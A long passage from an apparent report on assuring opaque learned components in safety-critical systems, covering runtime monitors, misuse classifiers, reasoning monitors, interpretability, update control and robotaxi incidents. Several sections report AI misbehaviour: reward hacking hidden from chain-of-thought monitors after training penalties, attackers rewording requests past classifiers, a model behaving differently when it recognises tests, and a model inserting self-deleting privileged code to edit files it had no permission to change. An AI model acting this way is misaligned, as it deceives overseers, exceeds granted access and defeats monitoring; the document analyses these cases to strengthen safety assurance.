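where T is the true answer. If the truth is 1, the network predicts 0.3 and its confidence is 0.5, the developers score 0.65. A low c therefore works like a hint, and a penalty for low values stops the network from taking the hint every time. The network ends up with low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. But c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the network changes.

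A stability check can treat the network as a black box. It makes, say, 100 altered copies of a picture, mainly changing the features that most affected the answer. If the network gives the original answer for 97 copies, the confidence is 97%. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a network can give the same answer to many unfamiliar pictures. They recommend using it only with other monitors.

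Even a very good out-of-distribution detector may miss many errors, because networks also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose 60% of the gear network's errors occur on unusual pictures, and the detector flags 95% of unusual pictures and 5% of ordinary ones. It will miss 41% of all errors (3% on unusual pictures and 38% on ordinary ones), although a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% effective.

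A second channel doesn't need to detect which inputs are unusual. Popov and colleagues put the accuracy of a good learned perception device at 80% to 99% per object, so car makers have a strong reason to combine several. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, two cameras with different algorithms each detect 85% of vehicles. If they fail independently, both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time. A majority vote of five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, is right 99.1% of the time.

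Those figures depend on why the sensors fail. Rain tends to cause inconsistent errors, which comparing the sensors can reveal. If a kind of object was missing from all the training data, every sensor may overlook it, and the majority vote will then be wrong with no sign of disagreement. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such correlated faults as common in learned components, and argues for using different kinds of algorithm or sensor instead of more copies of the same one.

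### People as monitors

People are generally poor at catching rare failures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A supervisor watching a network that errs once in 1,000 demands is looking for an even rarer event.

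Making the network more reliable can make its human supervisor less reliable. EASA warns that as AI systems improve, people will rely on them without fully understanding their limits. They may accept a wrong output without checking it, or leave a task undone because they assume the system will do it.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can depend on the supervisor. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, the last safeguard, was looking at a phone. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking to reduce false alarms.

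Even an attentive supervisor needs a way to intervene. When the student F-16 pilot lost consciousness, an instructor in another aircraft noticed the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover. The instructor couldn't do anything else without access to the student's controls.

### Arguing for independence

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats two safeguards that were counted as independent. To find such causes, engineers list everything the component and its monitor share, then separate what they can. The list can include sensors, power supplies, computers, maps, software libraries, training data and the people who wrote the requirements.

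Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the monitor different input data and a different computer. They also keep machine learning out of the monitor in their example, because it could make the monitor unverifiable too. If some dependence between the network and the monitor remains, they suggest justifying a figure for it and including it in the calculation. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands. Engineers can justify a claim that at most 5% of these errors have a cause that also stops the monitor from catching them, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the rest. Dangerous errors then get through about once in 17,000 demands. Even if the monitor caught all the rest, the rate would improve only to one in 20,000, so further work should go into removing shared causes.

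Running two copies of the same network on separate computers protects against a broken chip, but both copies will misread the same pictures. *GURU* notes that in the nuclear industry's operating experience with digital controls, the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that plants defend against these faults by using different designs. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that different designs give only limited protection. Two networks trained on the same labels also learn from the same labeling errors.

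### What a monitor needs from a frontier model

Runtime assurance needs a property that a simple program can check, enough time to act, and a safe fallback. With frontier models, there is often enough time and a fallback, but a checkable property is harder to find.

When the model controls a machine, the property can be physical. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex architecture for such systems, which limits what the model may do instead of verifying the model. A robot arm controlled by a frontier model can have the same speed limiter as any other robot arm. Some engineering work also has checkable answers. In *GURU*, learned agents do the work, a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm is the trusted alternative, and a set of rules determines which is used.

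Most text has no such test. A paragraph on the toxicity of a pesticide may help a farmer or a poisoner, and the right dose of a drug depends on the patient. Even the program that checks the airline's fault codes can't verify that the model chose the right code.

A chat service has more time to run checks than a car does, because it can hold back an answer for a second. When a model acts on its own, the developer can hold back irreversible actions, such as payments, as long as somebody has identified them. Neither approach helps when harm builds up over dozens of requests that each seem harmless.

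A safe fallback is often simpler for a chatbot, which can refuse to answer, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. But refusing can hurt someone who needs urgent medical advice, and a model that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable.

A fallback also has to handle the workload. The airline's mechanics file 200,000 reports a year, or about 550 a day. If people have to replace the model and need five minutes to sort each report, the work takes about 46 hours a day, or six full-time staff, and the airline has no fallback if it has let those people go.

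### Misuse classifiers

Since no simple program can recognise a harmful answer, developers train other models to do it. These misuse classifiers read users' requests, the model's answers or both, and block those that seem dangerous. They catch most attempts in published tests. When Anthropic tested an early version in 2025 on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to about 4%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by less than half a percentage point. In a public trial soon afterwards, a few of the several hundred participants still got past every stage.

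At the scale of a frontier model, even a good classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking one harmless request in 1,000. Out of a billion requests a day, it will block 950 dangerous ones and let 50 through, and it will also block about a million harmless ones. Refusing one harmless request in 1,000 may be tolerable, but people can't review a million blocked requests a day, and only about one in 1,000 of those would be dangerous.

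A monitor's catch rate also depends on whether users are trying to evade it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the coverage of its misuse safeguards and their robustness against attackers as separate evaluations, for hacking and for chemical and biological harm. A safety case needs both evaluations, because attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

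A misuse classifier is itself opaque, so it can't provide the kind of guarantee that the car's distance check does. It also probably shares some weaknesses with the model it monitors. If the model answers a question about poison when it is written as a crossword clue, a classifier trained on similar examples may miss it too. Developers should therefore measure the classifier's catch rate on requests that the model has answered dangerously, because catching requests that the model would have refused anyway adds little to the safety case.

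### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another model can check this text for problems that the answer doesn't reveal, such as a plan to pass a software test by tampering with it. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* studied how to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work properly. It found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

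In OpenAI's experiments, penalising bad reasoning a little during training produced more capable and better-behaved models. When bad reasoning was penalised more, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

Google found something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

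The training made the monitor less effective, but anyone who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that the training was working. Suppose the model takes a shortcut once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions. A shortcut would get past the monitor about once in 8,900 tasks at the start of training and about once in 2,700 by the end, or about once in 2,200 if shortcuts also became 26% more common. The penalty created a common-cause failure, because the same training shaped the model's behaviour and hid it from the monitor.

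This is one small run, and the size of the effect may differ in others. In a similar Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the effect. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But the penalty was accidental, so a policy against such penalties is weak evidence that none occurred. A safety case that relies on reading the reasoning needs training records showing what each reward or penalty was based on.

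It also needs evidence about how far a model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. Monitoring a model's text reveals less as the model does more of its reasoning this way.

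## Deciding whether the component must be explained

A pilot who hears the gear warning at 500 feet has about 40 seconds before touchdown to decide whether to believe it. An accident investigator can spend months on the same warning. Before anyone flies with the network, the engineers want to know whether its answers depend on the landing gear at all. Regulators ask for different information for each of these people, but they don't require anyone to understand all of the network's internal workings.

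### What regulators ask for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators from explanations for users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

For the first group, the applicant lists who needs an explanation and why, then documents methods that meet those needs. A method can explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the pictures that most strongly activate one part of the network. It can also explain a single output, as a heat map is meant to do. Under EASA's wording, the applicant can choose either kind or both.

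An explanation for users should help them judge whether an output is appropriate. EASA wants it to be short when time is limited, because a pilot can't absorb a long one in an emergency. For the gear network, a picture with the unlocked leg outlined would probably be enough. The need for user explanations generally grows with the system's authority, then disappears at Level 3B, where there is no user, although engineers and investigators still need their own explanations.

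EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. It also calls explainability impractical without learning assurance, so evidence of performance has to come first. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the June draft keeps the two kinds of explanation and treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who can't trace an output to a rule can at least show that the output occurred within those conditions.

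The FDA puts more weight on telling users what a device does and where it fails. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, recommends describing a device's purpose, performance, known biases and gaps in its data. It recommends describing the model's logic only when that information is "available and easily understood". The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks for a high-level description of the model's architecture on the label, along with its inputs, outputs and development data.

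| What the regulator asks for | What a manufacturer could supply | Does anyone have to understand the internals? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA: methods for explaining the model or its outputs | Heat maps for 500 of the gear network's errors | Partly |
| EASA: a level of confidence in each output | A score that engineers have checked against real error rates | No |
| EASA: records that let investigators reconstruct events | Stored pictures, answers and pilot actions | No |
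| EASA: explanations that users can act on | The picture, with the unlocked leg outlined | No |
| FDA: inputs, performance and limits | Results by age group, and a list of compatible scanners | No |
| FDA: the model's logic, when available | The factors that raised a patient's risk score | Only if the manufacturer can explain them |

American law does reward explanation in one area. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that a 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to be excluded, the software must let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well it explains its output.

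According to a summary in the National Law Review, the "basis" includes a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, together with the relevant facts about the patient. Even here, it doesn't mean the model's weights. A program that prints only "sepsis risk: 0.8" would presumably fail to provide this basis. The FDA wouldn't ban it, but would regulate it as a device and examine evidence that the clinician can't.

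Some pilots want a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on EASA's proposed rules, the European Cockpit Association calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their processing. Taken literally, this rule would exclude nearly every neural network that EASA's guidance covers.

### The case for judging by results

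*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London, argues against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribe both drugs because the drugs work. Medicine's theories have also often been wrong, so a regulator who insists on an explanation may choose a system with a plausible explanation over a more accurate one. London wants regulators to validate each system for a particular task and restrict it to that task.

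Drug development supports this. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although most start with a respectable theory of how they should work.

But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard for testing. Drug companies usually have to run randomised trials that measure what happens to patients, and most medical AI has never been tested in one. A tablet also contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs change with the scanner and the staff who use it.

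Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add a practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. If a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights part of the lung, a doctor who sees cloudiness there will probably assume that the network detected it too. But the network may have used the edge of the heart, or a texture that the scanner produced, and the map would look the same. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead of explanations for individual patients, though they consider explanation methods useful for checking a model across many cases.

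Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and several popular methods still produced much the same maps. Engineers can run this check with little effort, and a safety case that cites heat maps should report the result.

A correct explanation can make its reader less careful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Volunteers who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

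### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distrusts explanations of opaque models but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a model unless it reproduces the model, which would make the original unnecessary. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. One of Rudin's examples shows two almost identical heat maps for a picture of a dog, one meant to show why the picture would be classified as a husky and the other why it would be classified as a flute.

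Rudin proposes instead using a model that people can read from the start. American courts have estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with COMPAS, a program that can draw on more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin's team found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

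Readable models work best when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or the number of offences. Individual pixels don't have one, although Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples. A readable model can still perform badly. Epic's sepsis model was simple enough for the company's own staff to read, but it missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan.

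Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The milder rule would suit safety cases because it takes little work to follow and shows the reviewer what the developer gained by giving up a readable design. If the airline's frontier model filed 94% of defect reports correctly and a keyword list filed 93%, the airline would have to justify using an opaque component for a gain of one percentage point.

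For a frontier model in general use, no readable model comes close in performance, so neither rule would exclude it.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

If a test always matched real use exactly, London would be right. Knowing why the network gives its answers would not improve the estimate of how often it fails. Engineers need to know why when use differs from the test, because it helps them predict which differences will cause failures.

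Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone scored 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 at a third.

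A simplified example shows how such a network passes its test. Suppose a portable scanner prints the word "PORTABLE" on each picture, and staff use it mostly for patients too ill to walk. The test set has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 900 of whom had a portable scan, and 9,000 patients without pneumonia, 450 of whom had one. A network that responds only to the printed word catches 90% of the pneumonia cases and clears 95% of the other patients. It is right 94.5% of the time, and the formula for held-out tests puts its true accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of that.

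This guarantee is correct for hospitals like those in the test. In a hospital whose scanner prints nothing, the network catches no pneumonia. Its accuracy there is still 90%, because it clears all 9,000 patients without the disease.

A heat map that highlights the printed word gives engineers something to test. If they cover the word on the 900 portable scans of pneumonia patients, the catch rate across all pneumonia patients falls from 90% to zero. If they add it to the scans of the 9,000 patients without pneumonia, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 100%. These two experiments are much better evidence than the heat map, and neither requires reading the weights. Testing at another hospital could also have exposed the problem, though perhaps later and at greater cost.

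A heat map that highlighted the lungs would be poor evidence that the network was sound, because portable scanners may give the whole picture a slightly different grain. If the network relied on that grain instead, covering the word would not change its output.

Testing a component elsewhere doesn't always reveal its faults. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues (2015) explain that this was true in the data because hospitals rushed asthma patients with pneumonia into intensive care, which saved many of them. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned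 others that nobody could see.

Data from a second hospital would probably have confirmed the asthma rule, because that hospital would also have treated patients with asthma urgently. The rule becomes dangerous only when doctors act on it and withhold the care that made it true. A randomised trial could have revealed this, but perhaps only after patients had been harmed. A doctor who read the rule could see the problem immediately. This is the best argument for explanation, and it applies wherever using a model changes the conditions that produced its training data.

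### What internals have revealed about frontier models

A frontier model that behaves well because it recognises a test is doing so for the wrong reason. It may recognise the test from a cue such as an exam-style question, and the good behaviour may disappear when the cue is absent. Developers can't easily remove every cue, so some look for evidence inside the model.

Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable alternative. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. However, the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

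Researchers mainly use three other techniques. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, for instance to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into thousands or millions of "features", which researchers label by looking at the text that activates each one. In steering, researchers strengthen or suppress part of the activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

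Anthropic has reported results from such work in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which suppressing internal signs of test recognition led to more misbehaviour, is among the most useful for a safety case. It showed that changing the internal activity changed the behaviour, while the Mythos 5.2 audits only linked internal signs of test awareness to the model's choices. To estimate how much of the change in behaviour came merely from disturbing the network, researchers can suppress randomly chosen activity of the same strength.

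The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an early version that needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It inserted code that would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. Features that Anthropic associates with concealment were active at the time. This supports the suspicion that the model made the code delete itself at least partly to hide what it had done, though a careful reader of the log might have suspected that without this evidence. The evidence also depends on how accurately the features are labeled, since a feature that responds to stories about concealment may be active for other reasons.

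Researchers can check their methods more thoroughly on models with a known flaw. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the system supposedly gave it higher scores. Four teams who didn't know the hidden objective then looked for it. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so it's unclear how much access to the internals helped.

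Probes have done well in some tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set a probe to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, and it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers from a version of Llama 3.3. They still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. A probe can also fail when its inputs change. Google researchers reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes for detecting misuse generalized poorly from short texts to long ones, and designed new versions to address this. A probe is another learned component, so it needs its own domain and held-out test.

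Features can also miss information. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well ordinary probes and probes based on sparse autoencoder features detected harmful requests. The ordinary probes did better on unfamiliar kinds of request, which suggests the features had lost some of the relevant information. The team then lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

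### Can such evidence carry an argument alone?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic about interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to a brain scan that would very likely reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. Anthropic was aiming to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most model problems. If such a scan worked, it could support a safety argument even for a model that behaves perfectly in every test.

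Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, challenged such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers have no good way to show that nothing important is hidden there. Nanda still thinks the work is worth doing as one of several layers of protection, because a model that can fool its testers may not fool a probe as easily.

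The evidence so far favours Nanda's view. In every success described above, a method found either a flaw that researchers had planted or a behaviour that they had already noticed. To support the safety case on its own, a method would have to show that a dangerous tendency is absent, and nobody has measured how often current methods would miss one in a frontier model.

Evidence from internals is better suited to narrower claims. It can supply a defeater, a stated reason why a claim in the safety case might be false. If a probe detects that the model recognized the test in 90% of the runs that produced a clean result, the developer has to explain why that result should still count as evidence.

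Suppressing a model's recognition of tests could also support a claim that its good test results don't depend on that recognition. Suppose the developer suppresses recognition in 3,000 runs and sees no dangerous action. If suppression worked every time, the rule of three puts the failure rate in such situations below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If it worked in only 60% of the runs, only 1,800 count and the bound rises to one in 600. The developer therefore needs evidence of how often suppression works, and the fact that the model doesn't mention tests isn't enough.

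A safety case should include the claim that a method would find a hidden flaw only after somebody has measured how often the method misses one. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one flaw in 20, auditors would have to find all the flaws in about 60 separately prepared models. Marks and colleagues prepared one main model. The auditors would also need models without planted flaws, to measure false alarms, and they shouldn't know which models have planted flaws. Even a perfect score would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, because a tendency that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the network.

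Developers also have to keep the method separate from training. If they reward a model for not triggering a deception probe, training may produce deception that the probe can't detect, much as Google's accidental penalty removed mentions of shortcuts without removing the shortcuts. Further training can also change what a feature or probe responds to, so developers have to repeat the validation on the weights they release.

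## Controlling changes and monitoring the system in service

Suppose pilots report that the landing-gear network does badly when there is mud on the lens. Its engineers add 2,000 muddy pictures to the training data and train it for another day. On 10,000 held-out pictures, the new version makes 80 errors, down from 100 for the old one. However, 40 of those 80 errors are on pictures that the old version got right, and some of those pictures may have no mud.

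If an engineer changes the horn's limit from 500 feet to 600, traceability shows which requirements and tests the change affects, and the rest of the evidence still holds. Retraining adjusts the network's two million weights together, so engineers can't identify any behaviour that must have stayed the same. Approval of an opaque component therefore covers one version. Tests of the old version are still some evidence about the new one, since the two usually behave alike, but somebody has to check how alike they are. Engineers can rerun 10,000 pictures in minutes, but they can't repeat 300,000 hours of operation for every update.

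### Three policies on updates

Aviation's draft standard ED-324 covers only frozen models, which no longer learn once they are on the aircraft. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the description engineers use to build the aircraft's copy of the model leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which matter only in training. A manufacturer may replace the model later, but only with the aviation authority's approval.

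In the United States, a robotaxi company needs no approval for a new software release. If it finds a safety defect, it must tell the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fix the cars. This is called a recall even when no car goes back to a garage. NHTSA (2025) recorded a recall in May 2025 for Waymo cars that might drive into chains and gates, although Waymo had finished updating them in December 2024.

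The FDA's policy for medical devices lies between these two.

| | Aircraft (draft ED-324) | Medical devices with a change control plan | Robotaxis in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an update is good enough? | The aviation authority | The manufacturer, using a test that the FDA has authorised | The company |
| When can a fix reach users? | After the authority approves it | After it passes the test | As soon as the company is satisfied |
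| Main weakness | A known flaw may stay in service for a long time | The agreed test may not cover a new flaw | The public may be the first to encounter a new flaw |

Freezing a network makes most sense where a failure could be catastrophic and conventional equipment can do the job in the meantime. A frozen network still needs monitoring, because its performance can drop when its surroundings change. If an airline paints its wheel hubs white, the gear network will receive pictures unlike those in its tests. In September, EASA suggested that Asian and Pacific authorities ask applicants how they will detect such drift after approval.

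### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is part of a manufacturer's application to the FDA, which authorises the plan together with the device. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 recommends three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

One FDA example is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing many more patients. The guidance leaves the thresholds blank, so the numbers here are invented, as are some details of the plan.

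- Description of modifications: the manufacturer will retrain the model on new data from the same kinds of patients and equipment, at most twice a year, and install the same version in every hospital.
- Modification protocol: it sets out where the new data will come from, how clinicians will label them, who will keep the test data away from the developers, what counts as a pass, how hospitals will hear about the update and when the manufacturer will go back to the old version.
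- Impact assessment: nurses should respond faster if fewer alarms are false. The main risk is that the new version misses patients whom the old one would have caught, so the protocol sets a limit on this.

The original device catches 90% of episodes of instability and raises a false alarm in 12% of stable periods. The protocol tests each update on 1,000 episodes and 5,000 stable periods. An update passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of episodes caught lies above 87% and the interval for the false alarm rate lies below 12%. Three candidate updates might perform as follows.

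| Update | Episodes caught (95% interval) | False alarms (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5% (87.6–91.4%) | 9.0% (8.2–9.8%) | Pass |
| B | 88.0% (86.0–90.0%) | 6.0% (5.3–6.7%) | Fail: it may miss too many patients |
| C | 91.0% (89.2–92.8%) | 11.5% (10.6–12.4%) | Fail: no clear drop in false alarms |

The manufacturer can install update A without a new submission. Some hospitals might prefer update B, which halves the false alarms, but the manufacturer can't relax the threshold after seeing the result. To install B, it would have to ask the FDA to authorise a different plan.

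In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares each update with the original device. If it compared each update with the previous one instead, five updates could each lose three percentage points and still pass, and the device would end up catching 75% of episodes.

A bad update can also pass if the manufacturer makes enough attempts. A version that really catches only 87% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the first threshold. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts as well as access to the test data.

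The plan covers only the changes it describes. If the retrained model turned out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this, the FDA would require a new submission because the plan contains no agreed test for predictions. The FDA would also require one if the manufacturer had to change how it establishes the right answers. An update that departs from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and federal law forbids its sale.

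A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) suits an opaque component because the FDA reviews the test in advance, and would learn little from reading each new set of weights. However, an update could introduce a flaw that the test doesn't measure. To reduce this risk, the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific modifications and requires the device to keep its intended use. It will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts to each hospital, but these are harder to justify. A device that adapts in 200 hospitals could become 200 versions, each with little data to test it on.

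### Indicators tied to claims

An update can pass its test and still be dangerous, so the safety case also needs measurements from service, which UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes these indicators from evidence, which engineers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim. An indicator detects situations in which the claim might be false, so each indicator needs a claim and a threshold.

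Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi wrongly passes a loading school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 2,000 such buses a week. Cars exactly at the limit would average 0.8 violations every four weeks. Engineers might set the threshold at four violations in four weeks, which these cars would reach by chance only about once in eight years. If an update made the cars ten times worse, they would average eight violations in four weeks and have a 96% chance of reaching the threshold in that time.

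Wagner and Carlan call this a lagging indicator, because it measures harm or violations directly. By the time it reaches the threshold, four cars have driven past buses that children may have been boarding. A leading indicator measures something that tends to come earlier, such as how often the software wrongly concludes that a stopped school bus is waiting for the car to move. If an update raised this from once in 5,000 encounters to once in 100, the fleet would record about 20 cases in a week instead of one every two or three weeks. Some of these cars would stay stopped for other reasons. Engineers could also run the new software on recordings of old encounters and find the increase before release.

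Wagner and Carlan want engineers to find the cause of any threshold breach and then change either the system or the safety argument. The company may ground the fleet while they investigate. If it responds only by raising the threshold, it has changed its claim without defending the new one.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars failed in almost exactly this way in 2025. They already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, this behaviour appeared only with the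 August release.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Monitoring found the problem, but six weeks passed between the first case and the first repaired car. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason.

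Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, but the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after the software update. Another incident, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's view that human drivers handle school buses poorly. But better predictions can't prevent this kind of failure, because the error was in the remote worker's answer.

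Last month, NHTSA began examining whether the November update was an adequate remedy. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

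The incidents show that the cars still didn't always stay stopped for school buses after the update, but the update may have made such failures less frequent. To measure this, an indicator needs a count of encounters as well as failures. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes about 40 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

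Waymo responded faster to a different problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Narrowing the conditions of use is a good first response to a breach because it needs no new evidence about how a retrained network behaves. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

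### Cruise's fallback

Events in service can also disprove an assumption about the safe fallback. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

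Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions. Cruise later estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so even at the higher rate they had only about a 40% chance of encountering such a crash. Engineers could more realistically have found the problem by asking what would happen if somebody were under the car.

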